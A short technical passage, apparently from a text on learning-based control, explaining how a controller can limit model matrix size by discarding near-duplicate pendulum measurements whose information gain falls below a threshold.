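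Updating the model every 40 steps, as in the vehicle test, reduces the number of factorisations but not the size of the matrix. A controller can limit the size by storing only informative measurements. For example, when the pendulum rests at the edge of the forbidden range, it produces 100 nearly identical readings per second. Once ūᵀB_kū has fallen to 1% of σ², another reading adds only about 0.01 nats, so the controller can discard it.
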